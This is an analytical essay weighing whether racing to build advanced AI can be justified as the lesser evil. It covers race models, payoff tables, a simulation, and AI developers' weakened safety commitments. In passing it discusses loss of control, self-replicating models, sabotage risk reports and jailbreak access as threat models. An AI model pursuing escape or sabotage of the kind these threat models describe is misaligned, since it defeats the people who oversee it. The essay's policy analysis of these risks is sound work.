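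The allowance shrinks when holding back does less to lower the racer's chance of being first. If the racer would still be first 70 times in a hundred after holding back, racing changes the winner in only ten cases but adds risk in eighty, and the case for racing fails once a passes about 0.134. The allowance is even smaller for a single company. If one American developer's decision to race raises the American chance of being first from 78% to 80%, racing is justified only if it adds less than one percentage point to the chance that an American victory ends in catastrophe. The developer's allowance grows if it is more careful than the American companies that would otherwise take its place.

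How heavily a lapse counts depends less on its cause than on whether the company would fix it if it slowed down. A badly configured test environment, for example, may have nothing to do with competition. But if the company would find and fix it given six more months, and won't because it is racing, then racing keeps *a* high and the lapse counts at the heavier rate. The lighter rate applies only if the company would leave the lapse unfixed however much time it had, and companies are unlikely to offer that as a defence.

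A safety lapse that would happen even without racing also reduces how much danger racing can add before the case for it fails. If the company's danger without racing is 0.20 instead of 0.10, that limit falls from almost fourteen percentage points to less than nine.

These break-even points also favor the racer because they leave out the margin that a lesser-evil justification needs. A company with a = 0.23 would pass the test by about 0.005. Even if racing needs a smaller margin than the trolley problem does, the inputs are too rough for a difference that small to count as one.

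### How hurrying raises the risk

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain why racing should raise *a* even at a company with good intentions. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of models is current for half as long, so researchers have half the time to study it, or use it for safety research, before a stronger one replaces it. At every level of capability, the company will know less about keeping its systems safe than it would have at the slower pace.

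They also make a point about tests, building on a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range it knows how to handle. Testing can show a developer that it is about to leave that range, but this helps only if the developer can then stop. Suppose two companies run identical tests, but one is free to stop and the other is convinced that stopping would let China dominate the world. The tests protect the public much better at the first company. So a racer's extensive testing is little evidence of its safety unless the racer has also shown that a bad result would slow it down.

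Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out a serious counterargument before replying to it. Safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems, and may soon use those systems as researchers. If so, slowing AI also slows safety research, and holding back wouldn't lower a by much. Most lapses would then count at the lighter rate.

One reply to the argument about learning from capable systems is that it covers only technical problems. Better models aren't enough to keep AI out of the wrong hands or to reach an agreement with a government that is considering a preventive war, and legislatures can't work twice as fast just because the models do. This reply is convincing about those dangers but leaves the technical question open. The argument has little force, though, for a company choosing between releasing a model now and testing it for another two months, since the company already has the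 model and can study it while testing.

### Where the danger comes from

The inequality takes the value of a as given, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives it from a model of the race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from e = 0, where a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, to e = 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

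Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in another team's place is worth s·e to it. The cost is an added risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, if that formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams settle at half of full safety and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero.

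Each team in this model weighs its own risks correctly, and the danger comes from the competition between them. When μ is high, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little, so the danger is lower, but Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines μ.

The model is crude, since it assumes that the teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, feel equal enmity toward one another, and can neither leave the race nor agree to slow down. But it reveals a problem with how people argue for racing. Enmity corresponds roughly to the gap between D and E. Someone who stresses how terrible a Chinese victory would be raises D, and in the inequality a higher D justifies racing at a higher a. But a developer that believes D is high also has a stronger motive to cut its own safety, so its a is probably higher too. People who defend racing therefore can't combine the most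 frightening estimate of the rival with the most reassuring estimate of the racer as if the two were unconnected.

Armstrong and colleagues also model the case where the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader's level of safety is then its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. On their scale, a team gives up one unit of capability to go from no precautions to full precautions. A team with a lead of a quarter of a unit therefore takes a quarter of full precautions if e is 1, and half if e is 0.5. With two teams and e = 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because each team can now see how close the other is.

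This partly supports Aschenbrenner, who argued that a healthy lead would give the United States room to make its systems safe. A larger lead does lead to more safety in the model, but only because the leader has no better use for it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that an actual American government would use its lead that way. They write that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about safety, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. The same doubt applies to a company that keeps extending its lead and never uses it to make its systems safer.

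### How the rival reacts

Racing may also make the rival more dangerous. If Chinese developers hurry because American ones do, r rises as well as a. In the illustrative example, raising r from 0.15 to 0.20 lowers the break-even value of a only slightly, from about 0.237 to about 0.228, because the rival is first in only one case in five. The reaction matters much more if it changes who wins. If the rival's hurry also lowers the racer's chance of being first from 0.8 to 0.6, the break-even value falls to about 0.167.

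Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing provokes the rival by giving it reason to fear falling behind and to doubt that both sides could hold back. They don't believe the world was in a true race when they wrote in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many strong models were free to download. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view in October 2026. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. They add that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship advanced chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange in a race for survival.

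This evidence concerns what Chinese leaders say and do in public, and a government might hide a programme of this kind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race whatever happened, a case they call unrealistic because no country is certain to race. But many supporters of racing believe that China is close to certain to race, so they treat the effect of their own racing on China's decision as a minor correction to the calculation. Most of the disagreement between the two camps is about how likely China is to race regardless of what its rivals do.

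In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model when a country that is behind will cut corners on safety. Two states gain technical knowledge at an uncertain pace, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, use a safer but weaker version of the technology, or use a more powerful but riskier one. A disaster harms both states. They compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck won't cheat if they are likely to be caught, and those far behind give up. The worry is runners slightly behind, who can still win, but only by cheating. In the model, when the states are bitter enemies and the one behind is fairly capable, the shared risk falls if that state catches up.

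This complicates the plan to hold China back with export controls. A lead long enough to make China give up would lower the danger, but one that leaves it desperate and still in contention might raise r. More enmity never makes anyone safer in the model, but the model can't be used to determine whether a one-year lead would make China give up or leave it desperate.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can sometimes increase the total risk, because states respond by using more dangerous versions of it than they would otherwise risk. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the total risk. A racer that cites its safety research as evidence that its *a* is low therefore has to show that it didn't use the gains to go faster.

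### What being first would mean

In the inequality, the race ends with a winner who gains decisive power. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant supporters of racing this premise and examine its implications. They assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival.

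A state with nuclear weapons would then regard its rival's AI project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways to avoid this. The rival might not realise what is coming, but then there would be no reason to race against it. The racer might hide its progress, though this is unlikely for a project that needs so much energy and equipment. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race must be close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

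The inequality leaves out the risk of a war that breaks out before either side has finished. In the original example, with a at 0.10, about a 13% chance of such a war from racing would erase the whole advantage of racing, however careful the racer's engineers are. This assumes that the war would be as bad as any other catastrophe and that holding back carries no risk of war.

The same assumptions affect both a and E. A state would gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved too fast for others to catch up, but systems that improve that fast are also the hardest to control. Whoever controlled an AI that could defeat foreign armies could also use it against their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman think a race makes this worse because developers must work quickly and in secret, without public input. In the original example, racing would lose its advantage if it raised E from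 0.05 to a little over 0.19, even if the risk of losing control stayed the same.

Mateusz, who researched this question at Convergence Analysis, rejects the assumption that Katzke and Futerman grant. He separates claims that supporters of racing tend to treat as one. Even if an AI could in principle give one country complete dominance, and even if it would be good for that country to be the United States, it doesn't follow that the United States can build one soon, or that trying would still be its best option after other countries reacted. He notes that America failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents, and that its advantage over China is much smaller. If decisive power is out of reach, the race could end in a standoff like the one over nuclear weapons, with neither side dominant and both better armed.

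As Mateusz notes, someone can doubt that AI will bring decisive power and still believe that it could cause a catastrophe. That view lowers D in the inequality and leaves a and r unchanged. If D were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the break-even point would fall to about 0.147, and the racer could add fewer than five percentage points of danger. So anyone who expects a long contest with no final winner, as Anthropic says it does, should accept a stricter limit on lapses than someone who expects one side to win permanently.

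Theft would further reduce the value of winning the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach the second or third of five levels of security, while only the highest can keep out a determined state. If China can steal a finished model, an American company may finish first and China may still end up with nearly everything the company built. Security lapses therefore weaken the case for racing in a way the inequality does not include.

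### A calculation that favours racing

Not every quantitative analysis concludes that racing is a mistake. A writer frustrated with the quality of the debate published a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input many thousands of times from a range of plausible values and averages the results. To the writer's surprise, the simulation favored racing.

The simulation assigns extinction a value of 0 and a future built by an international project, under no time pressure, an average value of 1. The chance of catastrophe averages 10% if the United States wins a race, 20% if China wins one, and 15% if China builds the technology after the United States has dropped out. Without a catastrophe, these three futures are worth 0.95, 0.8 and 0.85 respectively. Racing scores 0.754 on average, compared with 0.722 for not racing, and its results vary less.

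These averages imply that the United States wins the race only about 53% of the time. The simulation puts China about a year behind, but it draws the two countries' arrival dates independently from ranges that span decades, so China often gets there first. The writer concedes that the dates shouldn't be fully independent, because if the technology turns out to be hard to build, it will be hard for both countries. The simulation also treats holding back as leaving the field, so China is certain to be first and v is 0. An American developer that has left the field can't cause a catastrophe, so there is no difference between lapses that racing causes and lapses that would occur anyway. The simulation doesn't cover proposals to slow down by a few months.

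Even here, the result depends on the racer being safer. If the American risk passes about 16%, with the other averages unchanged, racing loses. If it equals the Chinese risk of 20%, racing scores only about 0.70. The writer personally puts the chance of catastrophe at about 55% but used 10% for the simulation. Using 55% for the United States alone would defeat the case for racing, but anyone that pessimistic would presumably raise the Chinese figures as well. The result would then depend on how much of the danger comes from the technology rather than the developer.

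One reader objected that if China is well behind, the best way to race is to use the lead to reduce the risks rather than to finish as fast as possible. The writer agreed that a wider gap and earlier arrival dates could reverse the answer.

### Which numbers nobody can measure

Of the six numbers, w and v come closest to being measurable. Astral Codex Ten points out that China has no equivalent to American spending on data centres, and that the American advantage in computing power is still growing. This suggests that w is high. But v depends on what holding back means. A six-week delay might leave it almost equal to w, while a permanent American halt might bring it close to zero. Someone who argues against a short delay by describing the effects of a permanent halt is using too low a value for v.

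No one can estimate a or r from past cases, because no AI system has caused a catastrophe of this kind. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This shows widespread concern about the technology but doesn't measure the difference between two developers, which the inequality requires. The record of Chinese developers is also only indirect evidence about r. The effect of racing on a is even harder to establish, because it means comparing what a company did with what it would have done if it had held back, which no one can observe. The best evidence is probably in the company's own records of why it made a decision, such as a document showing that managers cut a test short because a competitor was about to release a model, but outsiders seldom see such records.

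D and E are partly political forecasts and partly moral judgements. Even people who agree about what China would do with the technology may disagree about how bad that would be compared with extinction. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. That view puts D well below 1. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials may do the opposite and accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. If D is 0.9 in the illustrative example, the break-even point rises to about 0.505, so racing could be the lesser evil even with a 50% chance of catastrophe. A reader who finds that absurd should conclude that D is lower than 0.9.

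Katzke and Futerman give a smaller example of the same problem. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it. A state that cares only about survival, and so regards Chinese dominance and a loss of control as equally bad, will build because 10% is less than 20%. But if a Chinese victory has an expected harm of 0.405, as in the illustrative example, the expected harm of holding back is about 0.08, and the state should wait. Their example also allows for an outcome that the inequality leaves out, in which the racer holds back and nobody builds the technology.

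Not knowing *a* doesn't by itself defeat the case for racing. If *a* is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.30, the racer can use the average, 0.20, and racing still has the lower expected harm, 0.273 against 0.301. But after an undercutting lapse, which shows that its tests are unreliable, a company no longer has grounds for giving the lower value as much weight as the higher one.

### A third option

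Besides racing or holding back alone, the racer could try to get the rival to hold back too. Let c be the chance that this attempt succeeds, and suppose that if it fails, the racer is no worse off than if it had simply held back. Suppose AI built under an agreement carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and does harm of 0.05 otherwise, so its expected harm is about 0.098. In the original example, with a at 0.10, the attempt is better than racing only if c is above about 51%. If racing has raised a to 0.20, c only has to be above about 14%.

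At 0.20, racing still passes the first test because it is better than holding back alone. A racer's lapses can therefore defeat the case for racing long before they make unilateral restraint the better choice, provided that an agreement is possible. The pro-racing simulation also supports this. It gives the international project a 2% risk of catastrophe, and seeking the project scores worse than racing if the chance of success is 10% (0.748) and better if it is 20% (0.774). Its averages put the break-even point at about 12%. The sceptic in the dialogue that presents the results finds 10% believable but 20% too high, so the dispute is over a difference of a few percentage points, which nobody can measure.

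A defender of racing can object that a country could negotiate while it races, since it would lose nothing if the talks failed and everyone would gain if they succeeded. This would be the best strategy if racing had no effect on c. Critics say it does, because a rival has less reason to believe offers of restraint from a country that is racing to dominate it. They may be right, though in arms control one side sometimes agrees to talk because the other is building weapons.

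Whether an agreement could hold depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing usually describe. In their payoff table, both states score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Neither wants to race if it is confident that the other won't, so the task is to create that confidence. A public promise to hold back as long as the other side does might help, and inspections would help more.

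Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar result. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a country scores 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. They cut the score for both racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers they have described, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring decisive power. Racing is then no longer better than holding back when the other country holds back. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, so a small disagreement about the value of racing alone, such as 3 versus 3.1, is enough to bring back the temptation to race.

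The value of racing alone depends partly on *a*, since a state gains little by being first with a system it can't control. Evidence that American developers are struggling to control their models lowers that value for the United States. It may also lower it for China, if Chinese leaders conclude that the technology is dangerous no matter who builds it. But they could conclude that the Americans are incompetent and that Chinese engineers would do better, and so still be tempted to race.

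Sharing safety research needs much less trust. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing this. They cite a Cold War precedent, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If shared research lowered r from 0.15 to 0.10 in the original example, the expected harm would fall from 0.197 to 0.190 if the racer races, and from 0.301 to 0.280 if it holds back. The break-even value of a would also fall, from 0.237 to about 0.218, because racing prevents less harm when the rival is safer.

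## Weakened safety commitments

Although nobody can measure how dangerous a racing developer's AI would be, the developer can say in advance what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Most safety statements require no sacrifice from a company, but a safety framework can commit it to an expensive response, such as delaying a model's release until safeguards are ready if the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

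The case for racing depends on how a company behaves when safety would slow it down. A company with time to spare will probably run its tests whoever is in charge, but the public needs to know what it will do when a competitor is about to release a model and the company's own safeguards aren't ready. The company can settle this in advance by publishing a promise to halt. The promise also gives the company's tests much of their value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that testing protects people only if the developer can stop when the results are bad.

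These promises are largely voluntary, though, and the company that made them can change them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power to appoint directors. The history of revisions is therefore part of the evidence, because a company that keeps a promise while it is easy to keep, and drops it when it begins to restrict what the company does, has given no reason to think it will be careful under pressure.

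### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) called it a "public commitment" meant to establish "clear expectations and accountability". The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a new level before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summarized this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept that sentence.

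Anthropic removed the commitment from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, compares the old and new policies point by point. Anthropic still commits to the ASL-3 safeguards, which it switched on in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. But it moved protection against theft by state-level attackers, which RAND calls Security Level 4, to its list of recommendations for the industry. Anthropic had also promised that once its models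 could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it would produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It now only recommends that developers make a strong argument of this type, at a later stage.

In exchange, the policy added a Risk Report and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, both of which Anthropic publishes. The Risk Report comes out every three to six months. It covers the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explains why the company went ahead. The Roadmap sets dated goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

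Later versions kept this structure. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification reassures readers without binding anyone. A more useful change that month let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared before the trial ended. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible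 for one company to implement alone. One example is RAND's Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states and which RAND describes as "currently not possible".

Ambiguous tests do little to justify dropping a promise to halt, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason for caution. Anthropic seems to have agreed at the time, since it switched on the stricter safeguards without being sure it needed them. An unattainable security requirement is a better reason, because it in effect turns the promise into one to stop for good, and few readers in 2023 would have thought Anthropic meant that.

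Anthropic's main reason, however, is competition. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This applies the same lesser-evil justification to a safety promise. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Courts would be unlikely to accept that as a choice-of-evils defence, because they require an imminent harm. Anthropic can reply that it is better to rewrite a policy calmly, before the higher levels arrive, than on the eve of a release. That is a good reason to settle the exception early, but it does not justify making the exception the normal policy.

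### Thresholds that moved

A developer can also weaken a promise by changing what triggers it, though some of these changes are harmless. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late under a rule that required them every three months. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one led to rushed work. It also downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching it would now prompt more testing instead of automatically requiring the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic no longer thought were needed for such abilities at the level it first had in mind. Any new system of rules needs corrections like these, and Anthropic reported its own failures voluntarily.

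Other changes are harder to accept. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat steps. But the old rule had made the company plan ahead, and when Anthropic rewrote the policy the following year, ASL-4 and above were still largely undefined.

Two months later Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the same month it put the standard into effect. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees under pressure from a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. This is sensible for the threat from amateur weapon-makers. But a developer that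 justifies racing also says it must stay ahead of China, and China could obtain a finished model through a compromised employee. Protection against state theft is now a recommendation for the industry, so Anthropic makes no unconditional promise to protect the lead that the case for racing depends on. It has set itself goals for better security and began work on them in 2026, so its actual security may be better than it has promised.

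On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the automated-research threshold at which its policy required an affirmative case. It added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy abolished that threshold, which was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The new threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which had previously defined the next level up.

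Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July. Under the July version, the threshold is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably in part because of automated research. If AI tools sped up the work dramatically but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed because, it says, the trend might continue. It concedes that the idea is hard to turn into a test.

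These revisions may all be reasonable as definitions. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the policy didn't require an affirmative case, so outsiders lost less than the rule's deletion suggests. The timing still counts against Anthropic. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also justified the rewrite by saying that burdensome consequences had given it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. If so, readers have reason to re-examine every earlier statement that a model hadn't crossed one.

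Developers also drop whole categories of danger from their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the second version of its framework, which no longer tracks persuasion. Under the first version, a model reached the highest level of danger if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Fortune (2025) reported that testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation and undermine democracy had gone from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI said that persuasion no longer fitted its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem in other ways. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. He accepts that society has to respond to much of the problem, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI.

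Persuasion deserves more attention in this debate because the case for racing depends on voters being able to restrain the winner. A company whose models could talk almost anyone into anything would be hard to restrain. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list, along with a reference to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no explanation.

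### Promises that depend on competitors

All three companies' frameworks contain, or have contained, some version of "we will if others do". The wording has changed a great deal since 2023.

| Date | Developer | When it may settle for weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop |
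| October 2024 | Anthropic | If another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | If other developers do not adopt similar protocols |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | By default at the highest levels, unless it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards |

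Anthropic's 2023 clause was close to a standard lesser-evil exception, since it applied only if the harm was imminent and enormous and a stronger AI could help against it. By 2024 a competitor's ordinary carelessness was enough, though Anthropic said that if it used the exception it would also press the US government to act. Williams and Freund describe the final step as a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of safeguards and could lower it if others' were lower, while under the new one it starts lower and raises its safeguards if others do, or if it is clearly ahead.

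OpenAI still has the older type of clause. The company writes that it "may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. Fortune reported criticism of the line and sought a comment from Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may use the clause only if overall risk does not rise. It also promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

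These clauses rest on marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what already exists. This reasoning makes sense for misuse, because a second unprotected model adds little if a terrorist can already get help from the first. It doesn't carry over to loss of control, because each developer's system may escape control separately. If two developers each run an independent 10% risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 19%. A competitor's carelessness therefore doesn't justify weaker safeguards against loss of control. If anything, it is a reason to be more careful, because the world can tolerate less additional risk.

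Clauses of this type also weaken the case for racing, which rests on a comparison between the racer and its rival. If the racer lowers its safeguards whenever the rival does, the difference in safety shrinks when the rival is most careless, which is when the racer most needs that difference to justify racing. A racer that matches its rival's safeguards can defend racing only on political grounds. In the previous section's illustrative example, the chance of catastrophe is 0.10 if the racer is first and 0.15 if the rival is. If the racer lets its own risk rise to 0.15, racing still does less harm, 0.235 against 0.301, but only because the example assumes that the rival would abuse its power much more. If the harm from that abuse is 0.1 instead of 0.3, racing does slightly more harm, 0.201 against 0.199.

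OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival preserves some difference between them, as long as outsiders can check it. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent. In an appendix, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall safety, and to delay until it can, if all those with highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. It also promises a significant effort to adopt any competitor's better safeguard that it could copy at similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay to do so. Williams and Freund welcome these promises to strengthen safety. But Anthropic is no longer bound by the promise to delay if even one competitor with a comparable model is careless.

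A conditional promise can be a good one. Katzke and Futerman think that both sides in an AI race would prefer mutual restraint if each were confident that the other would hold back, and in that situation "we will hold back if you do" is the right promise to make. Its value depends on whether anyone can tell when the condition holds. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to decide this and will have to use its best judgement. A competitor can't rely on a promise if only the company that made it can judge whether the condition has been met.

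The appendix contains one firm commitment to delay when Anthropic is ahead. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research, so weaker models aren't covered. The requirement for clear evidence is even harder to meet, and Anthropic will seldom meet it, because the leading American companies are often only months apart, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Being careful while ahead is also roughly what the race model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts a company would do anyway, out of self-interest.

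OpenAI made a very different conditional promise in its Charter of April 2018. It would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI was still publishing the Charter in 2025 and has never announced that any project met the condition.

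The OpenAI Charter contains the only promise among these documents to leave the race altogether. It covers the case in which a careful company is about to finish first, so a competitor cannot justify racing as the lesser evil. It would not apply to a Chinese project that OpenAI regarded as hostile to its values. However, OpenAI alone decides which projects are aligned and conscientious. Häggström describes an industry in which each new company began out of distrust of an earlier one, which suggests that OpenAI will never find a project that qualifies. The Charter also does not provide for several projects being close to finishing at the same time, which is roughly how the companies now describe their position.

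### An honest weaker promise

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They describe three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would mean falling behind and losing its capacity for safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and offered something in return. They prefer the last option because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and even a strong promise gives no protection if everyone expects the company to break it.

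This argument has considerable merit. False reassurance is itself harmful, since legislators who believe that companies will stop on their own have less reason to pass a law. Anthropic's critics also can't consistently claim both that the old promise was empty and that deleting it was a disaster. And Anthropic can still halt without a clause requiring it to. In November 2026, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports, paused general releases of new advanced models, although no incident had forced it to.

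Anthropic had options beyond these three. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have made smaller unconditional commitments, such as keeping a minimum number of safety staff or requiring board approval before any release above a certain capability. It could also have promised to pause for a limited period, since its argument about lone restraint concerns a company that stops while the others continue, and eventually drops out of the field.

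The argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the American companies that would take its place at the front. The old promise was some of Anthropic's best evidence for this, so giving up the promise weakened the argument Anthropic used to justify giving it up.

How much a company's deletion of its promise to halt proves depends on what a careful company would have done in the same position. Suppose, as in the previous section, that a company's risk of catastrophe when racing is either 0.10 or 0.30, and that outsiders think the two equally likely. Racing stops being the lesser evil when the expected risk passes about 0.237, which happens when the odds that the company is the dangerous type pass roughly two to one. The deletion therefore makes racing the worse choice only if a dangerous company would be more than about twice as likely as a safe one to delete the promise. If competition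 would force any sensible company to delete it, the deletion proves little. If a safe company would have found a way to keep some of it, the deletion may well be enough to make racing the worse choice.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks instead whether Anthropic broke its word. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but Williams and Freund think that it gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct people who took it that way. Some of them presumably relied on the promise, perhaps including recruits who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. Mowshowitz also points out that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and now prefers aspirational goals to specific commitments, was not at the company when it made the promises. The charge of going back on a promise therefore doesn't apply to him, though it could still apply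 to the company.

### How far the revisions weaken the case for racing

The revisions do little to outweigh the case for racing. Nothing went wrong because of them, and Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. Any added danger lies in the future, when a model may need protections that Anthropic no longer promises to have. If that happens, the added danger will count more heavily against racing, as any fault caused by racing does, because Anthropic says it changed the policy because of its competitors and so, by its own explanation, would have kept the stronger commitment in a slower race.

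The serious charge is that weakened commitments undercut the case for racing, and it applies most strongly to the deleted commitment to halt. Amodei gives an assurance in his essay that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, but that assurance isn't in the policy. Mowshowitz, commenting on the essay, complains that Amodei never explains how he would find out that he was wrong, or why he would then stop. Without the rule they used to point to, outsiders must now judge Amodei himself. They may judge him favourably, but a developer in a race can't ask the rest of the world to accept a risk on that basis when it refuses to trust anyone else in the same way.

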